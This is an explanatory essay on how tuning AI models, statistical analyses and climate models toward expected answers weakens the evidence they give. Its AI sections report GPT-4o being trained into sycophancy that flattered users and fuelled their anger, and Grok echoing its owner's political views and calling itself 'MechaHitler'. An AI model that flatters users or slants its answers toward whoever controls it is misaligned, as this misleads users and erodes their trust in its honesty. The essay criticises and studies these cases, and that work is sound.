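# How developers tune AI systems toward expected answers, and what that hides

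## What tuning an AI model means

Tuning an AI model means looking at its output, then changing its settings, training or instructions to bring that output closer to a target. The target can be a test score, an observation or a way of behaving, such as politeness. Everyone who builds a chatbot tunes it, usually many times and mostly for good reasons. Tuning becomes a problem when the target is an expected answer, one the developers already believed was correct, because the model's agreement can then be mistaken for confirmation.

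In a small public example from July 2025, a user of X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest current threat to western civilisation. Grok named misinformation and cited published risk assessments, including one from the World Economic Forum, according to Latin Times' *Musk Rails Against Own 'Idiotic' AI Chatbot Model Declaring Misinformation Biggest Threat* (2025). Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and added, "Will fix in the morning." The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Is Already Raging at Grok 4, His Idiotic New AI Chatbot* quotes the post and notes that Musk had earlier named declining birthrates as one of the biggest threats to western civilisation. New England Public Media (2025) reported that Grok's answer to the same question then changed to "low fertility rates".

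Musk held his belief before Grok's answer changed, so the new answer cannot count as a second opinion. Anyone who then asked Grok the question would have got Musk's view without being told it was his. The old answer was not neutral either, since it relied on one body of expert opinion, but it came with sources that readers could look up. Knowing how developers build a language model helps show where a company can make such a change.

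### From raw text to a released product

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, picking a likely continuation at each step. Which continuations are likely depends on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes building such models in a series of stages that overlap in practice.

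Developers first collect text from across the internet, delete duplicates, filter out harmful material and try to balance topics and languages. Each filter reflects someone's judgement about what the model should learn from. In pre-training, the model predicts how each passage continues, and a computer adjusts the model's weights slightly whenever the prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so developers don't repeat it to fix one odd answer. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text but has no consistent way of answering questions. Only the developer's staff see its output at this stage.

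Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples, ratings or rewards, and developers do much of their deliberate shaping at this stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Staff first train the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals score the answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals assess whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave. The developer chooses the examples and signals and decides how much each signal counts.

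Paid raters are often among the first to see the results. The AI company Anthropic uses crowd workers to choose between answers and to probe for failures, according to its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's training and testing.) Developers usually alternate between training and testing "until results show that the model meets desired specifications", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

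A system prompt is the standing instructions that the developer gives the model before any user writes to it. Editing it doesn't change the model's weights, so developers can do it quickly. Fortune (2025) reported in early July 2025 that users had noticed Grok's answers moving to the political right, and that one expert, Lucas Hansen, traced the shift to a system prompt that xAI had changed that Monday. The New York Times later tested this explanation by asking Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under system prompts that xAI had used at different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

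By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Because the questions stayed the same while the instructions changed, this is much better evidence than comparing a single reply before and after. It also suggests that instructions are an imprecise way to tune a model. xAI has a business version, "Unprompted Grok", whose answers The Decoder describes as more neutral, which again suggests that the public version's instructions are the source of the slant.

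An evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour, and a benchmark is a standard evaluation that many developers share. Testers also choose settings that can affect the results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, lists these settings: the wording of the question, the system message, the randomness in the model's choice of words, the software around the model and the method of scoring. On one popular programming benchmark, changing only the surrounding software changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11%.

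A developer's staff usually see a new model's scores first, and if they dislike them they can fine-tune the model again. A held-out test, one that played no part in building or adjusting the model, is therefore worth more than an ordinary one. But a test can easily stop being held out, either because somebody changes the model in response to the result or because test questions slip into the training data.

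Developers decide who gets a new model, when, and with what safeguards. At OpenAI, in-house experts spend time with the model in what staff call "vibe checks". The company also runs safety tests, then gives the model to a small number of users and looks at their reactions. In February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before letting its own staff widely use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It later offered the model only to selected partners, for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different safeguards, and Fable 5.1 is the form for general use. The public gets the version that passed the earlier checks, and people's reactions to it feed the next round of training.

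### Reasons for changing an answer

Some changes to a model are product design. A company may want its chatbot to be brief, formal or funny, and no fact about the world determines which it should be. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, the company hopes for curiosity, warmth and "a playful wit". If Claude then turns out playful, Anthropic has built what it intended, and nobody treats the playfulness as a discovery.

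Developers also correct known errors that they can judge by a standard independent of their own opinions. For example, a sum has a correct answer, and code either passes its tests or fails them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks to reward the model for answers they confirm. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes a simpler case. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme and answered "MechaHitler". Grok has no surname, so xAI could correct the reply without taking a side.

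Informed people disagree about some questions, such as what the biggest threat to western civilisation is. A developer who adjusts a model until its answer to such a question looks right has only their own view to judge by. In July, xAI rewrote Grok 4's system prompt because the model had been looking up Musk's posts when users asked what it thought about controversial subjects. The new prompt demanded "independent analysis" in place of the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. This is an improvement, because it specifies a way of reaching answers rather than a conclusion. Whether the answers became independent still depends on how the staff who tested the new prompt decided that it was working.

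In practice these categories are hard to tell apart, because a person who is sure of a contested belief will sincerely consider the opposite answer an error. Musk, for example, used the word "fix" for the planned change. A fair test is whether someone who disagrees with the developer could apply the same standard and reach the same verdict. Musk's critics would agree that Grok has no surname, but not all of them would agree about fertility.

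### What a trained-in answer is evidence of

When developers deliberately build a behaviour into a model, the behaviour shows that they succeeded, but it gives no independent support to the belief behind it.

The reason is elementary probability. An observation supports a belief to the extent that it is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. Write B for the belief and E for the event that the model states B. The odds on B after seeing E equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio

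P(E | B) / P(E | not B).

Suppose a team keeps adjusting a model until it states B. The model will then state B whether or not B is true, so both probabilities are close to 1, and so is their ratio. A reader who gave B even odds beforehand should still give it even odds. A reader who doesn't know about the tuning might assume that the model is four times as likely to state B if B is true than if B is false, and would move from 50% to 80% without any evidence for B. The ratio rises above 1 only if the tuning would have been harder, or would have failed, had B been false.

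Anthropic encountered this problem in its own tests when it showed several Claude models the full text of the constitution and asked each of them 25 times whether it endorsed the document. *Claude's Constitution*, a set of notes on the results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview opened with "yes" all 25 times, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed the constitution in 48% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16%. These differences are evidence about the models, and perhaps about how firmly the training took hold in each, but not about whether the constitution is good, because the constitution had shaped the training. Mythos Preview raised this circularity in all 25 of its endorsements, asking in one, "How much can my 'yes' mean?" The concern is correct, but it came from the same training as the "yes" and should be discounted to the same degree.

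A trained answer can also express uncertainty. When asked about its own experience, Mythos Preview often wrote that it did not know what it was. Anthropic's researchers traced such sentences with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, and often found material about uncertainty over whether models are conscious. The forum post *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* reproduces the finding, along with Anthropic's comment that it is relatively unsurprising because the constitution, which the company uses at various stages of training, raises these uncertainties.

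Doubt may well be the right attitude to the question, but the model's expression of doubt is no additional reason to doubt. Another post, *Background to Claude's uncertainty*, calls Claude's statements on the subject "massively confounded" by past instructions about how to respond, meaning that nobody can separate the effect of those instructions from other possible causes of the statements. Its author thinks the instructions were entirely well-intentioned.

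### Why developers cannot leave the model alone

Developers can only partly avoid influencing how a model answers contested questions. A base model reflects whatever mix of opinion its training text contained after filtering, and a company that leaves that mix unchanged is still making a choice. Training a model to decline such questions, or to list several views, is also tuning. Anthropic writes of Claude's personality that "even inaction is a kind of action", and concedes in the same passage that a commercial incentive might affect which traits it brings out. Any released model must also have some default behavior, even though, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* points out, no single default can capture every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

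Over many rounds of tuning, a model can come to favor what its developers believe, even if nobody is dishonest, its owner has no strong opinions, and every correction is justified. This happens when developers check surprising answers more closely than expected ones. They often find and fix real faults in the surprising answers, but miss the faults in the answers they expected.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a related failure, made in good faith, in which the model was tuned toward users' approval. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together they made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its other evaluations generally looked good and trial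 users seemed to like the model, though some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update, but within days it had changed the system prompt and begun a rollback.

OpenAI says its trials lacked the right signals, and its description of them suggests why. The trials measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the training had just begun to use as a reward signal. A good result on that measure partly showed that the model had learned to win approval, as it was trained to do. The team concealed nothing, but it gave too little weight to a few testers whose unease was not based on those clicks.

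## How reasonable choices add up to the expected result

Developers make many small decisions while tuning a model, and they could defend most of them. The same is true of researchers analysing data. Since about 2011, psychologists and statisticians have worked out how much such decisions can change a result, and most of their findings apply to people who are trying to be honest.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

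*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reports an experiment in which listening to a Beatles song appeared to make people younger. Twenty University of Pennsylvania undergraduates heard either "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track included with Windows 7, then gave their dates of birth. Adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, the average age was 20.1 in the Beatles group and 21.5 in the other group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.040), meaning that if the song had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large only 4% of the time.

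Everything in the report was true. The three psychologists had picked an impossible claim to show how easily an ordinary analysis can support one, and later in the same paper they printed what they had left out. They had tested 34 students in three groups, and the third group heard a children's song. They had asked a dozen questions, including the square root of 100 and how much the student would enjoy eating at a diner. They looked at the results after roughly every ten students and had no rule for when to stop collecting data. Without the adjustment for father's age, the gap shrank and p rose to 0.33.

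Simmons and colleagues call this flexibility "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning the defensible choices open to an analyst, any of which may change the result. Even routine work involves such choices. In about 30 articles from one psychology journal, they found researchers discarding reaction times as "too slow" at cut-offs from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is wrong, so an analyst can justify whichever one favours the expected result.

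A simulation used 15,000 sets of random numbers with no effect in them to measure how often a flexible analyst would find one anyway. A single planned test at the usual threshold has a false-positive rate of 5%.

| What the analyst is free to choose | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten people per group after a first look | 7.7% |
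| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three groups to compare | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

An analyst with all four freedoms is more likely than not to find an effect in pure noise. P-hacking means trying analyses until one is significant and then reporting that one. Simmons and colleagues think the cause is usually more innocent than the word suggests, because people who face an ambiguous choice tend to conclude sincerely that the option that worked was the right one.

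A short formula gives the general pattern. If an analyst runs k independent tests for effects that don't exist, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

At the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five independent tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Tests on the same data usually overlap, which lowers the chance. An analyst who chooses between two related outcomes and their average is running three tests. If these were independent, the chance would be 14%, but the simulation gave 9.5%.

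### Why one analysis can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that running only one analysis, as many researchers do, doesn't protect them from bias if they choose its details after seeing the data.

A statistical test can be written as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the analyst's choices, such as whom to exclude, what to adjust for and which groups to compare. In a preregistered study, the analyst publicly fixes φ before the data exist. An analyst who is fishing for a result computes the test for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead compute a single test, T(y; φ(y)), in which φ depends on the data. With different data, the same researcher would have chosen a different and equally sensible test.

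They illustrate this with an imaginary study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a maths problem when it concerns health care or the military. The theory is only that context matters. If the effect appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Either finding would seem to confirm the theory, and the researcher would need to test only the pattern already visible in the data.

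The increase in false positives is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a study has equal numbers of men and women, and there is no effect in either sex. The researcher sees a bigger difference in averages among the men and tests only them. Had the difference been bigger among the women, the researcher would have tested only the women. The test therefore gives a false positive whenever the larger difference passes the 5% significance threshold, which happens 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. Someone who ran both tests and hid the worse result would have the same false-positive rate.

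A p-value is a claim about how often a procedure would produce such a result by chance, and the procedure includes what the researcher would have done with other data. Analyses that the researcher never ran therefore matter, though Gelman and Loken admit that it may seem unfair to criticise researchers for them.

One of their real examples is a paper on men's arm circumference and their views on redistributing wealth. When the researchers used the questionnaire from their Danish study with American students, the expected pattern was not significant. They noticed that two questions fitted poorly with the others in the American sample, perhaps because European-style market intervention sounded odd there. After they removed those questions, the pattern became significant. Their reason is plausible, but a reader cannot know whether anyone would have examined the questions if the first result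 had been the expected one.

Forking paths do the most harm when effects are small and measurements are noisy. A large difference, measured precisely in a big sample, will appear under most of the choices an analyst might make.

### Checking only the unwelcome results

Something similar to the arm-circumference case happens in AI development. Developers look for a fault when an output disappoints them, but usually don't when it pleases them. They can be entirely honest both in looking for the fault and in fixing it.

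Suppose a team expects its model to give a certain answer. If the first version gives that answer, the team accepts it. If not, the team looks for a fault, finds a real one (complicated software nearly always has some), fixes it and tries again. If each version independently has a 20% chance of giving the expected answer, the chance that ten in a row all miss is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The team therefore has about an 89% chance of getting its expected answer within ten tries, compared with 20% for a single try, even though it faked nothing and fixed only real faults.

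Trying several versions weakens the evidence more than those figures suggest. Suppose each version has a 0.2 chance of giving the expected answer if the team's belief is false and a 0.6 chance if it is true. Agreement from the first version is then three times as likely if the belief is true, and should raise a reader's confidence in the belief from 50% to 75%. With up to ten tries, agreement is almost certain if the belief is true and 89% likely if it is false. The ratio falls to 1.12, so agreement should raise the reader's confidence to only 53%.

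Readers can judge the evidence much better if they know how many versions the team tried. If agreement came only on the third version, the likelihood ratio is (0.4² × 0.6) / (0.8² × 0.2) = 0.75, which is mild evidence against the belief. A team that reported only its final version would present the same result as confirmation.

Real rebuilds are not independent, because they share data, code and staff. And if the early faults were making the model less accurate, later versions deserve more trust. The problem is that the team stops looking for faults once it gets a welcome answer. If it kept searching just as hard, it would find some faults there too, and some of its welcome answers would disappear.

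Developers follow this kind of stopping rule when they alternate training and testing until a model meets its specification. The rule does little harm when the specification is that the code must run, because developers want running code and can check for it directly. It does more harm when the specification is a contested answer. Similar arithmetic applies when a company trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best score.

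### When many teams analyse the same data

All of this shows how flexible choices could affect results. To see how much they do in practice, researchers have given many teams the same data and the same question.

In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, to use the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not, so a journal that received only one of these analyses could easily have published either conclusion.

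According to Silberzahn and colleagues, the spread was not explained by peer ratings of the analyses' quality, the analysts' expertise or their prior beliefs about the effect. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the project and mainly blamed the research question, which they thought was so unclear that teams had interpreted it differently. If they are right, stating the question precisely would remove part of the spread. That is a good reason to be less pessimistic about statistics, but it is less help to readers of ordinary research, where a single team picks its own interpretation and nobody sees the alternatives.

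*The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (Korbmacher, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case in brain imaging, in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of scans. No two teams prepared the images in the same way, and the differences affected their conclusions.

In another large project, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as pensions, health care and unemployment benefits. Research teams each reproduced a well-known study that had found no effect, then extended it however they thought best, using international surveys from 1985 to 2016. The 71 teams, with 158 researchers, submitted 1,253 statistical models.

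No two teams got the same set of numbers. Most estimates were near zero, perhaps partly because every team started from a study that found no effect. But at the tenth percentile of the estimates, a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population reduced support for social programmes by about 7 percentage points, and at the ninetieth it increased support by about 5. Either figure would mean that modest immigration has large political consequences.

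Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, because they could choose between two main measures of immigration and six measures of support, and there is no reason immigration should affect opinions about housing and pensions in the same way. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and data that look suitable for testing it, rather than find the best test of one hypothesis. Both points seem right to me as a matter of logic, since loosely worded hypotheses are one source of analysts' freedom.

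Published economics shows the same sensitivity. Marginal Revolution's *The robustness reproducibility of the American Economic Review* (2025) quotes a study in which Douglas Campbell and colleagues retested the main results of 17 papers from that journal, using only alternative analyses that expert reviewers rated at least as valid as the original. On average, 51% of the alternatives were statistically significant, ranging from 0% for one paper to 93% for another, and the test statistics averaged 70% of their original size. If economists chose among equally good analyses without regard to the result, the alternatives should be about as strong as the originals. They were weaker, which points to selection, though some of it may come from journals that prefer to publish significant results.

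A specification curve shows this sensitivity for a single question by displaying the results from all the reasonable versions of an analysis. An analyst of the immigration data could, for example, measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net arrivals per year, and include every country or only some. Five such two-way choices make 32 versions. The analyst runs all of them, lines up the estimates from lowest to highest, and marks under each one the choices that produced it. Readers can then see whether a published estimate is in the middle of the curve or at one end, and which choices produced it.

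Somebody still has to decide which versions of the analysis are reasonable. The versions also share the same data, so a hundred that agree are far weaker evidence than a hundred separate studies. Both limits matter in the dispute over whether analysts steer their results.

### Do analysts find what they want to find?

Before the immigration teams saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used the answers to sort the teams into 31 pro-immigration, 31 moderate and 9 anti-immigration. They report that pro-immigration teams tended to find that immigration raises support for social programmes, while anti-immigration teams tended to find that it lowers support.

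The raw gap between pro-immigration and anti-immigration teams was small. For each one-point rise in the immigrant share, the pro-immigration teams' estimates averaged +1.4 percentage points and the anti-immigration teams' averaged −1.9. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines, skills, experience and team size, the gap grew to 8.5 points (p = 0.008). They traced 68% of it to combinations of five design decisions, including how to measure immigration and whether to use the 2016 survey. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

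The 2022 paper concluded from the same data that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Borjas and Breznau reply that its statistical model held the teams' design choices constant. If ideology affects results by influencing those choices, holding them constant removes the effect the model is meant to find. This argument about method is sound, but it doesn't show that the effect exists.

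*158 scientists used the same data, but their politics predicted the results* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Breznau at first expected the link between politics and results to vanish under other analyses. So Breznau and a collaborator ran a specification curve of 883 models, and ideology was significant at the 10% level in 88.2% of them. Breznau told Dolan that this showed they had not p-hacked their result.

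Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. They mainly object to the adjustment for disciplines, which compares teams only with others in the same disciplinary category. A team alone in its category has no comparison, so it contributes nothing to the estimated effect of ideology. This excluded four teams and 80 estimates that ran against the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the categories to bring those teams back, the effect was no longer significant. They also object that Borjas and Breznau constructed the outcome and weighted the estimates differently from the 2022 paper.

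The critics then ran their own specification curve with 84 models. Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes their finding that the effect of ideology was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 81 of them. The three exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants of it. The post also relays a more general warning that when a link is near zero in the raw data and appears only after an adjustment, the analyst needs a theory of why the adjustment should reveal it. The critics found no such theory in the paper. Borjas and Breznau do say that discipline matters because training shapes both politics and methods. That is a reason to adjust for discipline, but it doesn't explain why the gap should grow after the adjustment.

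Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, answered that the critics had offered no new evidence that called for a correction, and that the charge of a coding error was "simply false". A preprint of the reply by Breznau and Borjas (2026) adds that perhaps Auspurg and Brüderl are biased too, since they have rechecked more than ten studies and found fault with every one. They may be, but people who recheck studies often pick ones that already look doubtful, and Auspurg and Brüderl's record on other studies doesn't settle how to treat the four missing teams.

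The significance threshold became a side issue. *The new rule in economics* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, mocks the original paper for awarding a star at p < 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05, and the reply for loosening the threshold to 0.20. The criticism is fair and weakens the 88.2% figure in particular, but it does not affect the 8.5-point gap, which easily passes the usual threshold if one accepts the model behind it.

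Most of the 883 models find an effect and 81 out of 84 do not because the two sets cover different choices. The 883 combined specifications that already appeared in Borjas and Breznau's own tables, so they could not test choices that those tables never varied. Auspurg and Brüderl varied the coding of disciplines, the weights and the unit of analysis more widely. Their curve tests this particular claim more thoroughly and makes it look fragile. It doesn't show that ideology has no influence, because a moderate effect could easily go undetected with only nine anti-immigration teams, and some researchers may have hidden unpopular views from the organisers.

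Supporters of immigration may not all want the same result. One reader commented under the Stats and Society post that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programmes.

The organisers also asked researchers what they expected to find, as distinct from what they wanted. In the *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), Borjas and Breznau report that a team's prior belief in the hypothesis did not significantly predict its estimates. Belief was almost unrelated to views on immigration policy, with a correlation of −0.08. Testing the effect of belief is a more direct way to check whether analysts find the answer they expect than testing the effect of policy views. But the test was weak because 92% of the researchers gave one of two neighbouring answers, that immigration somewhat reduces support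 or that it has no effect.

The many-analyst studies therefore give strong evidence that competent people can get widely different results from the same data, but they do not settle whether ideology influences the analysts. Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory. They suggest that researchers may stop looking once they reach an appealing result, which is the uneven scrutiny described in the worked example. Testing this would require a record of every analysis each team tried and abandoned, but the teams submitted only the models they chose to report. Such a record is easier to collect when the analysts are AI agents.

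## How climate modellers tune toward known warming

Unlike the immigration teams, some climate modellers have published which result they were aiming for, what they changed to reach it and what went wrong. They are in a similar position to an AI developer who already has an answer in mind, because thermometers had recorded the past century's warming before anyone built the current models. When a model reproduces that warming, its builders may have tuned it to do so.

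### Why a climate model needs tuning

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. The boxes are typically 25 to 300 kilometres wide (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017, *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*). Most clouds are far smaller, so the model can't calculate them from the laws of motion. Instead it uses simplified formulas called parameterisations. One might estimate how much of a box is cloudy from the box's average humidity. These formulas contain numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as the rate at which rising clouds mix with the surrounding air across a whole box. Modellers have to choose these numbers, and a wide range of values is often consistent with observations.

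The choice matters because the planet's energy budget is finely balanced. The Sun supplies about 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe, and nearly all of that energy has to leave or the model's temperature will drift. Hourdin and colleagues say that a change of 1 watt per square metre in this balance typically shifts a model's average temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 kelvin (K), which is the same as 0.5 to 1.5 degrees Celsius. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, but scientists know that figure only to within several watts, so modellers can't get the temperature right from cloud physics alone.

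Modellers often adjust how fast ice crystals fall. If the crystals fall faster, the model has fewer ice clouds, so it absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat to space. Modellers look for a speed at which incoming and outgoing energy balance. They usually tune in stages, starting with single formulas, then the atmosphere and the ocean separately, and finally the combined model.

Tuning for energy balance is easy to defend, because modellers of any opinion would accept the same standard. Tuning to match the past century's warming, about 1 K, is harder to defend. Many people judge a model by whether it reproduces that warming, which isn't a fair test if the modellers adjusted the model to match it.

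### What 23 modelling centres reported

In August and September 2014, Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 centres that build climate models, taking one answer from each. Twenty-two said they adjusted parameters to give their models the properties they wanted. Seventy percent rated the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere as a decisive target. Sixty-five percent frequently adjusted the formulas for cloud droplets and ice crystals, a larger share than for any other formulas.

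The climate modelling centres surveyed disagreed about how much weight to give past warming. Thirty-five per cent (about eight centres) rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing their model, while 30% (about seven) said they would not consider it at all. The survey was small, and the respondents were groups attending a meeting about tuning, so they may have been more comfortable with tuning than other modellers.

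Hourdin and colleagues describe several ways a centre can steer its model toward the observed warming without explicitly tuning to it. Modellers can stop changing a sensitive parameter once the match is good, leave out a poorly understood process that would worsen the match, or replace a formula that they suspect makes the model too sensitive. In the earlier worked example, the same rule of stopping at a good match raised the chance of a welcome answer from 20% to 89%. Someone who follows that rule could honestly say that they had never tuned to the temperature record. Hourdin and colleagues doubt that even the developers can be sure whether a model was tuned to the record, because its history is long and complicated.

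Until recently, outsiders had little chance of finding out how a climate model had been tuned. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), centres around the world run the same experiments so that researchers can compare the results. Its fifth round, CMIP5, did not require the centres to document their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that many modellers saw tuning as an unavoidable but dirty job, closer to engineering than science and not worth writing up. They add that some may have feared that describing it would give arguments to people who reject climate projections.

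The second explanation is controversial. In the 2016 RealClimate post *Tuning in to climate models*, the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt quotes Bjorn Stevens of the Hamburg group, who told *Science* that "the community became defensive". Schmidt calls the idea of a taboo "demonstrably untrue", because papers had discussed tuning for years. But he also says that most of these discussions were brief and that the information was hard to collect and compare. A reader in 2012 would have had this difficulty whether the modellers were afraid to discuss tuning or just uninterested in it.

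### How the Hamburg team lowered its model's sensitivity

Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) describe in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* how the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg tuned its global climate model to match past warming. The work centred on the model's climate sensitivity, meaning how much it would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled.

The institute's previous model had a sensitivity of 3.5 K and warmed somewhat more over the twentieth century than the planet did. After using it for CMIP5, the team discovered programming errors that affected energy conservation and the treatment of partly cloudy boxes. They finished a corrected version of the model's atmosphere in late October 2013 and soon found that its sensitivity was about 7 K. As the corrected model warmed, it quickly lost tropical low clouds, which reflect sunlight to space.

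Fixing real errors had thus made the model's behaviour much less believable, since the old model's plausible sensitivity had depended partly on its mistakes. This is a case of compensating errors, two or more faults that cancel in the output and so stay hidden there.

The team refused to put the mistakes back. They could have offset the extra warming with more cooling from aerosols, the fine particles in air pollution that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, but at the time they did not plan to add these effects. Instead, they decided to lower the model's sensitivity and aimed for 3 K. When this proved difficult, they discussed rejecting any version above 4 K. Mauritsen and Roeckner think they would also have rejected a version below 2 K, though they never produced one. The team based the 3 K target on their collective experience as of 2014 and did not calculate which sensitivity the temperature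 record implied.

They also needed a quick way to measure sensitivity. The standard method is to quadruple the carbon dioxide in the full model and run it for 150 simulated years. Before that, the ocean has to settle, which takes weeks or months of real time. The team instead ran the atmosphere alone twice, for ten simulated years each, once with observed sea temperatures and once with the sea surface 4 K warmer. The difference in the energy balance, divided by 4 K, gave the feedback parameter λ, which measures how strongly the planet sheds extra heat as it warms. They then estimated

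new sensitivity ≈ 3.5 K × (λ of the old model / λ of the new one).

In the corrected model, λ was about half its old value, which gave the estimate of 7 K. Both runs could finish overnight, so the team could check the sensitivity of each new version almost as routinely as an AI developer checks a benchmark score.

The most effective control was the rate at which shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air. With little mixing, nearly all the low cloud sat in the bottom kilometre of the atmosphere, where rising air dried it out as the climate warmed. With more mixing, moisture also formed clouds higher up, and gains there roughly offset the losses below. In an early test, the team multiplied the mixing rate by ten, which removed most of the increase in sensitivity. Mauritsen and Roeckner report that this change did not make other parts of the model worse.

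Later changes pushed the sensitivity back up to 4.8 K. The team found the settings responsible and built another version, but its sea ice was too thin and too little rain fell on tropical land. Their earlier fixes for those two problems had raised the sensitivity, so they needed a compromise. They found one after discovering that they could also lower the sensitivity through stratocumulus, low sheets of cloud beneath a layer of warmer air. The finished model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 K.

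Averaged over 100 simulations, the model follows the observed warming very closely. This match shows that the tuning worked, but it is weak evidence that the model represents clouds correctly, because the team would have kept adjusting a model that warmed too much. Mauritsen and Roeckner likewise write that such a match cannot be "a purely empirical result". For the same reason, the model's sensitivity of 2.8 K should not count as a new estimate of the Earth's sensitivity.

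The pair had already argued in a 2015 conference abstract, *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model to match 20th Century warming*, that building models to match the observed warming is to some extent "practically unavoidable" and that modellers might as well do it explicitly. With the 2020 paper they published their notes on the settings and feedback in each experiment, so other researchers can see the failed versions as well as the final one.

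In the RealClimate post, Schmidt wrote that Mauritsen and Roeckner were probably justified in avoiding a sensitivity of 7 K, because plenty of other evidence rules out so high a value, but that they were not justified in tuning to a specific value. Mauritsen and Roeckner answer this kind of criticism by saying that they were trying to match the temperature record, and that sensitivity was only a means of doing so. But their account of the daily work partly supports Schmidt. The number they monitored was the sensitivity, and the 3 K they aimed for had been a famous best estimate since a 1979 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues.

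Mauritsen and Roeckner also suggest that other groups may have quietly dropped models like their 7 K version. They say their own experience supports this, but they cannot tell how common it is. If development decisions varied at random, a few models should have very high sensitivities, but the CMIP3 and CMIP5 collections contained fewer than this would predict. There may have been too few models for the gap to mean much, and some models in the next round, CMIP6, did have higher sensitivities.

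### Errors that cancel in the past and not in the future

The Hamburg team chose to change sensitivity, but aerosols offer modellers another way to reach the same past warming. Hourdin and colleagues give an approximate formula for the warming a model produces while the heating influence on it gradually grows:

warming ≈ F / (κ − λ).

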